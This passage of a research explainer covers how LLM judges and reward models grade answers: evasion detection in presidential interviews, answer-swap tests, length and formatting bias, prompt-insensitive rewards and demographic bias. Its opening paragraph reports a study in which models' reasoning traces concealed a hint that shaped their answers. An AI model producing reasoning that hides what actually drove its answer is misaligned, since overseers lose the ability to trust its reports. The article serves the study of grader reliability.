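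An answer can also depend on a hint that the trace never mentions. Zaman and Srivastava collected traces that models had written after seeing a hint but without acknowledging it. They then gave the traces back to the models with the hint removed from the question. In three small models, traces written after a professor's hint still made the hinted answer more likely, so the hint had affected the answer through the reasoning. Because their judge had missed many acknowledgments, the researchers repeated two other tests of whether the traces mattered to the answers, using only traces that contained none of the hint's words. The overall results held.

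## Whether an answer addresses the question

Graders that mistake mentioning a claim for endorsing it can also mistake a reply about the question's subject for an answer to the question. Suppose a reporter asks, "When will the council decide whether to close Main Street?" The table gives three replies and their word overlap with the question, measured as the number of distinct words that appear in both texts divided by the number that appear in either (the Jaccard index).

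| Reply | Word overlap | Answers the question |
|---|---|---|
| "The street would close on 1 June." | 0.21 | At most in part |
| "At the first meeting after the budget passes." | 0.06 | Yes |
| "The council will decide whether to close Main Street when the time is right." | 0.77 | No |

The last reply contains every word of the question but gives the reporter no information, while the only full answer shares just the word "the" with the question. All three replies are fluent and about the closure, so a grader that judges only fluency or topic can't distinguish them.

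A grader has to work out what information the question calls for, what would count as an answer, and whether the reply supplies it, and it can fail at each step. Suppose the question is when a council will decide on a closure. A grader that confuses the date of the decision with the date of the closure will accept 1 June. One that accepts only calendar dates will reject a reply that names the budget meeting. One that checks only for a phrase that looks like a time will accept "when the time is right", which doesn't specify one.

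We can make the last step more exact by treating a question as a set of possible answers, here the days on which the council might decide. A complete answer leaves one day, a partial answer rules out some days, and an evasive reply rules out none. The budget reply leaves one day for anyone who knows the council's calendar. The June reply rules out days after the street closes, since the council would have to decide before then, so a generous reader might call it a partial answer.

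A text usually shares words with the text it responds to, so graders may be tempted to rely on word overlap. Šindelář and Bojar (2025), in *Overview of the Sensemaking Task at the ELOQUENT 2025 Lab*, describe a test in which language models read a fact-checker's explanation and chose which of up to five statements by the same politician it addressed. The models were right 83 percent of the time when the correct statement had at least 1.5 times the word overlap of any other, and 44 percent of the time otherwise. Šindelář and Bojar note that the two groups of items may also differ in meaning, so overlap may not explain the whole gap in accuracy.

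### Answers swapped within a topic

The same lab, a set of shared tests for language models, also tested graders directly. Each grader received a section of text, a question and an answer, and scored the answer from 0 to 100. The texts came from seven sources, including fact-checks, a history textbook and a university lecture. Language models wrote most of the answers. Two teams submitted valid graders, built on Gemma 3 27B and Mistral 7B, and the organisers added GPT-4.1 nano.

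In one test, the organisers replaced each answer with an answer to a different question about the same section, or about the same kind of material if the section had no other question. In another, they kept the answer and changed the question, for example by replacing it or shuffling its words. The overview gives a set of mean scores for each test, but its captions and main text are inconsistent about which set belongs to which test.

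| Grader | Original pairs | Swapped answers by the captions, changed questions by the text | Changed questions by the captions, swapped answers by the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 82.9 | 67.4 | 59.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 62.5 | 58.8 | 57.7 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 65.5 | 49.4 | 26.4 |

On either reading, the graders gave high scores to pairs that should have scored close to zero. Mistral hardly distinguished the mismatched pairs from the originals. Its scores had a standard deviation of about 48, as they would if it had given only 0 or 100, so it seems to have accepted outright almost as many mismatched pairs as original ones.

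Gemma and GPT-4.1 nano were better at detecting other kinds of damage. When the organisers shuffled the words of the answer or replaced the source text with unrelated material, Gemma's mean score fell to 32.9 and GPT-4.1 nano's to 13.3. Both graders penalised garbled language or the wrong subject more than a mismatch between texts on the same subject, which is consistent with relying on fluency and topic.

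The size of the effect is uncertain. Many of the original answers were poor, so the first column doesn't show how the graders score good answers. Gemma gave answers written by experts an average of 94.7. The organisers also multiplied every score of 1 or less by 100, because the graders sometimes switched to a scale from 0 to 1. They had reason to think that a score of 1 never meant 1 out of 100, but any that did would have become full marks. All three graders are small models from 2025 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest current judges.

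### Evasive answers in presidential interviews

A larger test uses answers from US presidents, who are practised at evading questions. *SemEval-2026 Task 6* (Thomas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a task on whether presidents answered interviewers' questions, part of SemEval, a yearly series of shared tasks in language processing. The data come from White House transcripts of 287 interviews between 2006 and 2023, with multi-part questions split into single ones. There are 3,448 question-answer pairs for training, 308 for development and 237 for the final evaluation.

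These interviews probably contain more skilful evasion than most text that graders see. Politicians gave clear replies to 39 to 46 percent of questions in televised interviews, compared with 70 to 89 percent for other people, according to an analysis of five earlier studies cited in *SG-UniBuc-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (Stefan and Nisioi, 2026).

Systems had to choose one of three clarity labels in the first subtask and one of nine evasion labels in the second. Each evasion label belongs to one clarity label.

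| Clarity label | Evasion label | What the reply does |
|---|---|---|
| Clear reply | Explicit | States the requested information |
| Ambivalent | Implicit | Lets the listener infer it |
| Ambivalent | Partial | Supplies some of it |
| Ambivalent | General | Stays on topic but is too vague to supply it |
| Ambivalent | Dodging | Talks about something else |
| Ambivalent | Deflection | Picks up the subject but turns it to another point |
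| Clear non-reply | Declining to answer | Refuses openly |
| Clear non-reply | Claims ignorance | Says that the speaker doesn't know |
| Clear non-reply | Clarification | Asks what the question means |

Three annotators labeled a shared set of 317 pairs. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two labelers, was 0.64 on clarity and 0.48 on evasion type. Stefan and Nisioi's counts for the development set show what the lower figure means in practice. All three annotators chose the same evasion label on 125 of the 308 pairs, and two of the three did on another 150. In a two-to-one split, one of the three possible pairs of annotators agrees, so two annotators picked at random would agree on

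(125 + 150/3) / 308 = 57 percent

of the items. The same calculation gives 82 percent for clarity, using the counts in Tzouvaras, Skianis and Voulodimos (2026), *CSE-UOI at SemEval-2026 Task 6*.

The best of 41 entries on clarity reached a macro-F1 of 0.89, and the next two reached 0.85. The middle entry in the organisers' table scored 0.75, although Tzouvaras and colleagues give the median as 0.72. The best of 33 entries on evasion type scored 0.68, the second 0.61 and the middle one 0.45. Evasion type has nine labels rather than three, which leaves more room for error, and some of the nine are rare. For example, the training data include only 79 partial answers.

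### Which labels graders confuse

Most errors in grading clarity come from confusing clear and ambivalent replies. The system built by Tzouvaras and colleagues, one of the two that scored 0.85, made 53 errors on the development set. It confused clear and ambivalent replies in 46 of them, and ambivalent replies and clear non-replies in the other seven. It never confused a clear reply with a clear non-reply. People also have trouble telling clear replies from ambivalent ones. Their agreement (kappa) is 0.65 on that distinction and 0.97 on the distinction between clear replies and clear non-replies.

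A likely reason is that many non-replies are recognizable without the question. "I'm not going to comment" is a refusal whatever the interviewer asked, whereas "We'll be doing a speech on Thursday" is a clear reply to some questions and not to others. Results for individual evasion labels fit this explanation. Stefan and Nisioi's RoBERTa-based classifier correctly labeled 71 percent of requests for clarification and 61 percent of refusals, but only 31 percent of general replies, 28 percent of implicit ones and none of the partial ones. The amount of training data doesn't explain the pattern, since there were only 92 requests for clarification, compared with 488 implicit replies.

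The Thursday reply is one that the classifier got wrong. The interviewer had asked whether the president would give his acceptance speech in Charlotte or "here". The reply gave a day but no place, and the classifier labeled it explicit. The mistake resembles accepting 1 June as the date of the council's decision, because the reply is definite about something the interviewer didn't ask. The system's separate clarity label, "ambivalent", was correct but contradicted the evasion label.

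Syed and Pedersen (2026), in *Duluth at SemEval-2026 Task 6*, found similar cues when they read another trained classifier's errors. Concrete claims seemed to push it towards "clear reply" even when qualifications followed, and tentative wording seemed to push it towards "ambivalent" even when the reply was direct. They inferred these cues, both of which are in the reply alone, from examples and didn't test whether changing the wording changed the label.

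On the development set, Syed and Pedersen's classifier labeled 28 percent of ambivalent replies as clear and 29 percent of clear replies as ambivalent. For the system built by Tzouvaras and colleagues, the figures were 10 and 32 percent. If topical overlap were the main cause of errors, both systems should have accepted ambivalent replies more often than they rejected clear ones. Overlap may still explain many of the false acceptances, but it can't explain why the stronger system labeled so many clear replies as ambivalent.

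Disagreement among the human annotators explains some of the errors. Tzouvaras and colleagues' system was wrong on 11 percent of the pairs whose clarity label was unanimous and on 33 percent of those with a two-to-one split. But most pairs had unanimous labels, so the system disagreed with all three annotators in 25 of its 53 errors.

### Accepting any annotator's label

Each pair has a single reference label for the answer's clarity. For evasion type, according to the task page for SemEval's *CLARITY*, a system is right if it matches any of the three annotators. This rule avoids penalizing a system for choosing one of several defensible labels, but it makes disputed items easier to get right. Someone guessing at random among nine labels has one chance in nine on a unanimous item and three in nine when all the annotators differ.

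Stefan and Nisioi's system matched the majority label on 58 percent of the items where the annotators were unanimous and 32 percent of those where they split two to one. When matching any annotator's label counted as correct, it was right on 59 percent of all 308 items, which implies about 60 percent of the disputed ones. The lenient rule therefore removed the whole difference between undisputed and disputed items. It also prevents a simple comparison with people, because each of the three annotators would score 100 percent by definition.

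### Topic and clarity in the same interviews

Prahallad, Choudarypally and colleagues (2026) used these interviews to test the same model on a content judgment and a relational judgment. In *Prompt-Based Clarity Evaluation and Topic Detection in Political Question Answering*, they had GPT-5.2 label the topic, clarity and evasion type of about 2,000 question-answer pairs. The 14 topics included immigration and healthcare. The table gives accuracy in percent.

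| Prompt | Topic | Clarity | Evasion type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 60 | 59 | 28 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 74 | 60 | 34 |
| Reasoning with examples | not tested | 64 | 32 |

With the simple prompt, GPT-5.2 did about equally well on topic and clarity, although topic is much harder to guess because it has 14 labels and clarity has three. Always answering "ambivalent" on clarity would have been right for roughly half of the pairs, judging by the published precision and recall. Reasoning added 14 points on topic and one on clarity. This is what the hypothesis predicts, and differences in the texts can't explain it because both tasks use the same ones.

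However, the topic result may have little to do with reasoning. The annotators chose each topic from the question alone, while the simple prompt told GPT-5.2 to use both the question and the answer. If a president answered a question about healthcare by talking about the economy, the model could reasonably have chosen the economy and been marked wrong. The reasoning prompt told it to start with what the question was about, which is closer to the annotators' rule.

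The clarity prompts had a different problem. In the reasoning prompt, as in the Main Street example, the model had to identify the core request, decide whether the answer supplied it ("Yes, Partial, or No"), and then choose a label. These steps suggest that a reply supplying nothing is a clear non-reply. But in the SemEval scheme, a president who changes the subject is dodging, which counts as ambivalent. A grader could therefore correctly judge that a reply supplies nothing and still choose the wrong label. Prahallad and colleagues report many errors between these two labels. GPT-5.2 was also too strict, labeling only 42 percent of clear replies as clear.

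These figures are also well below what other LLMs achieved on clarity. Before any correction, the two models used by Tzouvaras and colleagues together labeled 81 percent of the development pairs correctly. The 60 percent in the table therefore mostly reflects how the researchers set up the task, so it is weak evidence of a limit on how well LLMs can judge the relation between two texts.

### How the best systems improved

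The winning team, TeleAI, first identified the type of evasion and then looked up the clarity label that the type belongs to. Thomas and colleagues report that, to classify evasion types, TeleAI had an LLM first separate the three kinds of non-reply from everything else and give a confidence level. Non-replies classified with low or medium confidence went through a second round, with definitions, advice on commonly confused labels and examples of borderline cases. A further prompt sorted the remaining replies into the other six types.

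Tzouvaras and colleagues also started with evasion types. They ran xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast and Google's Gemini 3 Flash five times each on every question-answer pair. They defined all nine labels in the prompt and had the models compare the topic of the question with that of the answer, then check for a direct answer, an inferable one, a refusal and so on. One advantage of this approach is that many evasion errors, about 59 percent here, don't change the clarity label. If a grader mistakes dodging for deflection, for example, the label is "ambivalent" either way.

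Definitions helped even when the model chose the clarity label directly. In *CLaC at SemEval-2026 Task 6*, Turk, Miquet-Westphal and Kosseim (2026) refined a prompt for GPT-5, mainly by listing the evasion types under each clarity label, and macro-F1 on the development set rose from 64.4 to 71.5. At least some of the difficulty therefore came from not explaining what the labels covered, which a developer can fix.

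Turk and colleagues also tried adding the interviewer's full turn to the question being judged. This raised the LLMs' average score by 4.7 points but lowered the trained classifiers' average by 2.4. BERTweet similarly did worse at judging replies to rumors when it was given the original tweet. The best systems in the SemEval task were all LLMs, while trained classifiers levelled off at about 0.76 to 0.81 on clarity.

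A system can also score higher without comparing question and answer any better. Tzouvaras and colleagues added a rule that changed Gemini's vote to "ambivalent" for pairs on which Gemini wrote at length and Grok's five answers weren't unanimous. The rule raised macro-F1 on the evaluation set from 0.81 to 0.85, a net gain of eight correct pairs. It suits this task because a reply that leaves graders unsure may well be ambiguous, but it wouldn't help a grader tell which question a reply answers.

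The list of steps in their prompt was also incomplete. A model's final label was right more often when it contradicted the model's own answers to the steps than when it matched them (71 versus 65 percent for Grok, and 73 versus 64 percent for Gemini). The researchers explain this as further thought correcting a first impression. Alternatively, the steps may have been too crude, since the first is to check whether the topics match, and a mismatch is treated as a sign of dodging.

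Judging clarity therefore becomes easier with definitions and a better order of decisions, which account for much of the gap between the weaker LLM results and the best ones. Partial answers may be a harder problem, because the grader has to match each part of a request with what the reply supplies. Grok was right on 9 percent of the 23 partial answers in the evaluation set and Gemini on 26 percent, compared with 71 and 64 percent of the 14 in the development set. The low figures could partly reflect a change in how the annotators used the labels, since "deflection" appears among the labels of 51 development pairs and no evaluation pairs.

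## Reward models that score an answer with little regard to the prompt

The LLM judges in the SemEval task had instructions to compare each reply with the question, but a reward model gets no such instructions. It learns what a better answer looks like from pairs of answers to the same prompt, and it may be able to learn most of this from the answers alone.

### What the training loss leaves open

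To see why, split the reward for prompt x and answer y into three parts:

r(x, y) = a(x) + b(y) + c(x, y)

Here a(x) depends only on the prompt, b(y) depends only on the answer, and c(x, y) depends on how the two go together. The split is unique, up to a constant, if c averages to zero over the prompts for each answer and over the answers for each prompt.

Reward models usually learn through the Bradley-Terry model, the formula given earlier for the probability that one answer is better than another. For a preferred answer y₁ and a rejected answer y₂, the loss is

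−ln σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The difference inside the brackets equals

[b(y₁) − b(y₂)] + [c(x, y₁) − c(x, y₂)].

The prompt's own contribution, a(x), has canceled. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) proves that the loss therefore does not constrain it. The remaining terms, b and c, can each lower the loss, but only c requires the model to compare the answer with the prompt.

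Suppose the longer answer is the preferred one in 80 percent of the training pairs. A model that has learned nothing gives each answer a 50 percent chance, and its average loss is ln 2, or 0.693. A model that ignores the prompt and simply adds ln 4 (about 1.39) to the reward of the longer answer gives that answer an 80 percent chance. Its average loss is

−0.8 ln 0.8 − 0.2 ln 0.2 = 0.500.

Length alone removed 28 percent of the loss and ranked four in five pairs correctly. Format and tone may account for some of the rest.

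The remaining pairs don't force the model to use the prompt either. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, point out that because so many answers are possible, any particular pair usually appears in the data with only one prompt. Suppose the prompt is "What did the last closure do to the shops?", the preferred answer is "Shops there lost a third of their trade", and the rejected answer is "It would begin on 1 June". A model can fit this pair by setting b to 2 for the answer about trade and 0 for the answer about the date, which gives the answer about trade an 88 percent chance of being preferred. If a user later asks "When would the closure begin?", the model still gives the answer about trade the same 88 percent chance.

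The training data could prevent this by including both prompts with the same two answers. If d is the difference in b between the answers, the total loss on the two items is

−ln σ(d) − ln σ(−d),

which is lowest when d is zero and the model is guessing. To do better, the model would have to learn c. This is the same remedy as pairing each reply about Main Street with two opposite posts, and ordinary preference data rarely contain such pairs.

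### Length and format

Length predicts preferences because people usually prefer more detailed answers, which tend to be longer (*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, 2026). A reward model's reliance on length becomes harmful when the shorter answer is better.

Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) measured this in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, using two benchmarks in which a reward model picks the better of two answers. They divided RewardBench by whether the better answer was longer or shorter. In RM-Bench, which has answers in several styles, the better answer has the more elaborate style in the "easy" part and the plainer style in the "hard" part. The table shows accuracy in percent.

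| Reward model | Better answer longer | Better answer shorter | Better answer more elaborate | Better answer plainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM (2B) | 89.9 | 89.3 | 86.7 | 45.7 |
| FsfairX (7B) | 95.1 | 77.9 | 88.4 | 49.8 |
| INF (70B) | 96.7 | 95.7 | 92.8 | 52.4 |

FsfairX scored 17 points lower when the better answer was shorter. The other two models did almost as well on those pairs as on the rest, so difficulty alone can't explain the drop. But on RM-Bench, all three fell to roughly chance when the better answer was the plainer one, so even the two with no apparent length bias on RewardBench can rely heavily on style.

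In one of Shinoda and colleagues' examples, the prompt is a question about why leaves change color in autumn. One answer is long, uses bold text and contains a made-up "autumn hormone", and the other is short and correct. FsfairX scored the false answer −3.0312 and the correct one −3.0468, which amounts to a 50.4 percent preference for the false answer. The formatting had roughly canceled out the factual error.

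Other reward models have the same problem. In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested five, which averaged 52.5 percent accuracy on the hard part of RM-Bench. On a set of human votes chosen so that style conflicted with the preferred answer, the models scored between 20 and 51 percent. In the models that scored far below 50 percent, style usually outweighed whatever else they had learned. Editing the models' final layer to reduce the influence of attributes such as length and confidence raised average accuracy to about 61 percent on the hard part of RM-Bench and about 51 percent on the human votes, which is still roughly chance.

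*SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of formatting by scoring the same words with and without Markdown, the markup that produces headings and bold text. Using 500 such pairs, the researchers found features inside the reward models that responded to the markup, mostly in the first few layers. Switching off ten of these features raised accuracy on the hard part of RM-Bench by an average of 7.3 points across six models.

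These biases show that b(y) is large, but not that c(x, y) is small. A reward model could favor long answers and still check each one against its prompt. To find out whether it does, researchers have to keep the answers fixed and change the prompt.

### Scores under the wrong prompt

Mao and colleagues tested QRM-Llama3-8B, a reward model that did well on common benchmarks. They took pairs of answers from two of its training datasets, replaced each prompt with random others and recalculated the difference in reward between the two answers. The differences stayed centered on their original values, so most of the model's preference between two answers came from the answers themselves.

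They then worked out how to divide the difference into a part that doesn't depend on the prompt and a part that does. Let Δ(x) be the difference in reward between two answers under prompt x. The prompt-free part is the number d for which

E[σ(Δ(x) − d)] = 1/2,

where the average is over prompts, weighted by how likely each is to have produced the two answers. After d has been subtracted, the model has no overall preference between the answers until it sees a particular prompt. For example, if the difference is 3 under the original prompt and 2 and 1 under two equally likely others, then d is 2, and the original prompt accounts for only 1 of the 3 points. If the difference is 3 under one prompt and −3 under another, d is zero and the whole preference depends on the prompt. Mao and colleagues used d during training to update the model first on pairs with a small prompt-free difference, leaving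 the others for later, and report that this improved how well the model handled new prompts.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski obtained a result that seems to show that reward models do take the prompt into account. They scored each answer under its own prompt and under four random wrong ones. In six reward models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the right prompt gave the highest score 88 to 99 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent by chance. A wrong prompt lowered the average score by 1.1 to 3.7 standard deviations. When they replaced the answers with one stock reply ("Thank you for your question. I will do my best to help."), the right prompt gave the highest score only as often as expected by chance, so the effect came from the match between prompt and answer.

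The two results are compatible because Mao and colleagues looked at the difference between two answers' scores, and Modrzejewski and Radzikowski at the score of one answer. Suppose a reward model scores replies to the earlier question of when the council will decide on Main Street. It gives 2 points to a polished but evasive reply and 1 point to a blunt but direct one. It then adds 4 points to any reply on the same subject as the prompt, and half a point to a reply that answers the question.

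| Reply | Prompt about the council's decision | Prompt about cooking rice |
|---|---|---|
| Evasive | 2 + 4 = 6 | 2 |
| Direct | 1 + 4 + 0.5 = 5.5 | 1 |

This model would pass Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's test every time, because both replies score much higher under the right prompt. But both get the same 4 points for being on topic, so those points don't affect which reply ranks higher, and the evasive reply wins under either prompt. A reward model can therefore be very good at detecting that an answer belongs to another conversation and still rank the answers within a conversation mostly by style.

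Mao and colleagues' result is also consistent with correct grading in some cases. If one answer is clear and the other is garbled, the clear one is still better written under an unrelated prompt, and a person forced to choose would probably choose it too. A stable difference is a mistake only when the new prompt should have reversed or removed the preference.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also had a language model write prompts that were closer to the originals but asked for something else within a related task. These prompts lowered the scores by 1.1 to 2.6 standard deviations. For five of the six models, the drop was clearly smaller than with a random prompt, but it is large enough to show that the models detect more than a complete change of subject.

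Bradley-Terry training doesn't prevent a model from learning to match answers with prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small models from the same starting point on the same pairs of answers. The Bradley-Terry version scored answers about 2.0 standard deviations lower when they were paired with the wrong prompt, and a version trained to predict each answer's rating scored them about 2.8 lower. Some of this ability may come from the underlying language model, which has already learned which texts tend to follow which.

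### Removing the question from mathematics problems

A mathematical solution is objectively right or wrong for a given question, so it is easier to see what a reward model loses without the question. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested four reward models built to grade mathematical reasoning: two from the Skywork-o1 series, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and two based on Llama 3.1 8B. One of the Llama models scores a whole solution at once, and the other three models score each step. All four were trained on labels of correct and incorrect work, so the Bradley-Terry derivation doesn't apply to them directly. They could still learn a similar shortcut, because a solution alone often shows signs of being right or wrong, such as an arithmetic error.

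The questions came from five collections, ranging from grade-school problems in GSM8K to competition problems in OlympiadBench. For the first experiment, Xu and colleagues generated 32 solutions per question and measured how much each solution's score changed when they altered the input. Removing the question changed the scores less than removing half of the solution's steps did. Removing all the steps and leaving only the final answer generally changed them most. Attaching a question from another problem had a moderate effect, and replacing the numbers in the question with random ones had a large effect, especially on GSM8K.

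The second experiment tested whether the reward models could still pick out correct solutions. A language model wrote several solutions to each question, and the reward model chose the one with the highest score. The table gives the percentage of chosen solutions that were correct, averaged over four collections. The Qwen solver wrote 16 solutions per question and the Llama solver wrote eight.

| Solver and reward model | No selection | Full input | No question | Wrong question | Last half of steps removed |
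|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B, Skywork 1.5B | 64.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 65.4 | 64.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B, Skywork 7B | 64.4 | 67.4 | 67.2 | 64.7 | 64.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Llama whole-solution | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 | 32.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Llama step-by-step | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 23.2 | 29.7 |

With the smaller Skywork model, accuracy was 66.5 percent with the question and 66.1 percent without it. Xu and colleagues take results like this as evidence that reward models rely mainly on the reasoning steps and hardly at all on the problem. But this comparison left little room for a difference. The Qwen solver was already right 64.4 percent of the time without any selection, so a reward model that chose at random would have scored only about two points lower than one with the full input. Differences of a few tenths of a point are also within the noise. With eight solutions instead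 of 16, the same reward model scored higher on one of the collections when it didn't see the question (86.4 percent) than when it did (84.6 percent).

The results for the weaker Llama solver are more informative because selection made a bigger difference. The whole-solution reward model improved accuracy by 10.4 points with the full input and by 7.4 points without the question, so the solution alone provided about 70 percent of the benefit. For the step-by-step model, the share was 77 percent.

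This still doesn't mean that the models neglect the question, because a worked solution often repeats it. For example, a reader of "Anna has 12 apples and gives away 5, so she has 12 − 5 = 7 left" can reconstruct the problem and check the answer. Deleting the question removes little information here, and even a perfect grader would do nearly as well without it. In the earlier notation, I(Y; A | B) is small, as it is for a reply that opens with "I completely disagree with you".

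The wrong-question condition is a better test, because a reward model that ignored the question would do equally well with a wrong question and with no question. The Llama models did about 8 points worse with a wrong question, and their choices became no better than random. The larger Skywork model also lost nearly all of its benefit. These reward models compare the solution with the question when there is one, and a mismatch disrupts their scores.

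The large shifts on GSM8K suggest that the models also detect finer mismatches than a change of subject. When only the numbers in a question change, the topic and most of the wording stay the same, so a grader has to compare details to detect the mismatch. But Xu and colleagues report only the size of each shift, not its direction, so it isn't certain that the scores of formerly correct solutions fell, as they should have. Changed numbers also moved the scores more than a completely different question did, which is odd because a solution to another problem is at least as wrong. One possible reason is that a model trained to catch calculation errors treats a conflicting number as one, while its training data included few solutions to the wrong problem.

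Xu and colleagues' title describes the results better than their claim that the question matters little. The models can, to some extent, check whether a solution is consistent with a question, which is a relational judgment. The experiments don't show whether they could do this for answers that don't repeat the question, where a grader would need the prompt most.

### Predicting the prompt from the answer

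If a good answer reveals what the question was, developers could use this to train reward models. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, built a decoder that tries to work out the prompt from the answer. It takes a numerical representation of the answer, u, and predicts a vector that represents the prompt, x. The score of an answer is the squared error of that prediction,

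s(x, y) = ‖Lu + b − x‖²,

where L and b (here a vector of constants) are what the decoder learns. A low score means that the prompt is easy to recover. The researchers trained the decoder on 20,000 prompts with four answers each, written by different models or people. What the four answers share is mostly the subject of the prompt, while their length and tone vary, so the decoder should learn to ignore style.

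They then added the score to the Bradley-Terry loss:

−ln σ([r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)] + k[s(x, y₁) − s(x, y₂)]).

The constant k sets how much the score counts. Suppose the reward model scores the preferred answer 1 point higher than the other. Ordinary training would give the next update a strength of 1 − σ(1), or 0.27. If the preferred answer also reveals the prompt better, making the added term −1, the strength rises to 1 − σ(0), or 0.50. If it reveals the prompt less well, making the term +1, the strength falls to 1 − σ(2), or 0.12. The reward model therefore learns more from pairs in which the preferred answer also fits the prompt better.

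With this change, a reward model based on Gemma 2 9B improved from 83.22 to 86.83 percent on RewardBench. Most of the improvement came from reasoning (82.9 to 89.9 percent) and difficult chat (63.4 to 68.9). The gain may be slightly inflated, because the researchers report the result for the best-performing value of k. RRM, an earlier method that adds artificial training pairs to weaken the link between style and preference, achieved much of the same gain, reaching 85.9 percent on the same model. It did slightly better than the new method on a smaller model.

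Lu and colleagues also found that the decoder could not tell preferred answers from rejected ones. On 300 pairs, the preferred answer had the better score 48.7 percent of the time, no better than chance. The decoder did work for its intended purpose. When the researchers rewrote preferred answers to be longer or more flattering, it favored the original 87.7 percent of the time.

The 48.7 percent figure suggests that rejected answers are about as on-topic as preferred ones. Two thirds of the 300 pairs came from a benchmark with deliberately difficult choices, but the scores of preferred and rejected answers were also distributed almost identically in the 70,000 training pairs. This does not mean that people's preferences have nothing to do with how well an answer fits the prompt. The decoder recovers something close to the subject of the prompt, and two solutions to the same equation are both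 about that equation, even if one of them is wrong.

If so, the points for being on the subject cancel in nearly every training pair, as in the council example. Such data contain too few off-topic answers to teach a reward model to reject them. The data can teach it about style and general quality, or about finer matters such as whether an answer gives what the question asked for. To judge the finer matters, the model has to use the prompt, but style is probably easier to learn.

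Another of Lu and colleagues' tests fits this explanation. They made two long versions of each good answer, one that stayed on topic and one that drifted slightly from the question while remaining fluent and polite. The ordinary reward model scored the on-topic version higher exactly half the time, and the new one did so 64.2 percent of the time. Reward models that can detect an answer to a completely different prompt may therefore miss one that drifts slightly off topic.

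The method also shows that closeness to the prompt is an imperfect measure of a good answer. If a user asks for help with something dangerous, the right response may be a refusal that says little about the subject. Lu and colleagues had to switch off the extra term when the preferred answer fit the prompt much worse than the rejected one. Even so, accuracy on safety fell from 89.7 to 88.2 percent for the larger model and from 83.2 to 79.1 percent for the smaller one. They also warn that their score may favor an answer that is on topic but false.

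### Reacting to details that shouldn't matter

A reward model's score can also depend on the prompt in ways it shouldn't. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they describe a person as black or white, or as female or male. They used 1,737 pairs in which this detail should not affect the answer, such as requests for cooking instructions. A language model wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B scored every answer under both versions of the prompt. They analysed only the answers that fit both versions without rewording, so b(y) was the same each time and any difference in score must have come from a(x) or c(x, y).

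| | White minus black | Male minus female |
|---|---|---|
| Average difference in reward | +0.243 | +0.236 |
| Comparisons in which the white or male prompt scored higher | 69.0% | 73.8% |
| Difference for answers written for the white or male prompt | +0.331 | +0.379 |
| Difference for answers written for the black or female prompt | +0.153 | +0.088 |

Identical answers scored higher on average when the prompt described a white person or a man. Demir and colleagues separate this into two effects. The first is a constant bonus for white and male prompts, which is the average of the last two rows (about 0.24 for race and 0.23 for gender). The second is a bonus an answer gets when it is scored with the prompt the model wrote it for, which is half the difference between those rows (0.09 for race and 0.15 for gender).

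The constant bonus is part of a(x), so it cancels when a developer compares answers to the same prompt, but not when the developer pools answers to many prompts and keeps the highest-scoring ones. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski point out that adding a constant to every score for one prompt leaves the ranking of its answers unchanged but can change which answers pass such a filter. A bonus of this kind would tend to make the filter keep more answers to prompts that describe white people and men, even if the answers to other prompts were equally good.

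The own-prompt bonus is part of c(x, y) and affects how answers to the same prompt are ranked. If a reward model rates two answers equally under the female prompt, one written for each version, the answer written for a man would score 0.291 higher than the other under the male prompt. That corresponds to a 57 percent chance of being preferred, instead of 50 percent. For race, the figure is 54 percent. The effect on any one comparison is small, but reinforcement learning makes many such comparisons, and Demir and colleagues found that training on this reward model increased the differences in how a language model treated the groups.

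The results come from one reward model and answers by one small language model, so the size of the effect may not generalize. Reward models are also stable in some ways that they should be. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski reworded prompts without changing the request, the rewording accounted for no more than about 5 percent of the variation in scores.

A developer who tested only whether changing the prompt changes the reward would count the demographic effect as a success. The test has to distinguish changes that alter what a good answer is from changes that don't. A list of words to ignore can't do this, because the same word should change the reward for some requests and not for others. Demir and colleagues classed 379 other pairs as ones in which race or gender does affect the correct answer, for example because it changes a health risk or because the user asked for notable female filmmakers.

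## What the grader is shown and how it compares the texts

The reward models in these studies had the prompt but often made too little use of it. Other graders are never shown the second text, so even a skilled grader can't compare the two. For example, a grader that sees only the sentence "Main Street takings fell by a third during the closure" can't tell whether it contradicts a council report.

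Information theory makes this limit exact. Let A be the report, B the sentence, Y the correct label and R the label that the grader assigns. A blind grader, which sees B without A, works out R from B alone. The data-processing inequality then gives

I(Y; R) ≤ I(Y; B).

No grader, from a word counter to the best language model, can add information about the label by processing a text. Of the two terms in the chain rule given earlier, a blind grader can use I(Y; B) but not I(Y; A | B).

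The missing information also limits accuracy. By Fano's inequality, the error rate e on a label with two values satisfies

−e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e) ≥ H(Y | B),

where H(Y | B) is the uncertainty about the label, in bits, that remains after reading B. If half a bit remains, e is at least 0.11, so no blind grader can be right more than 89 percent of the time. If a whole bit remains, as when every reply appears with two opposite posts, the best possible accuracy is 50 percent.

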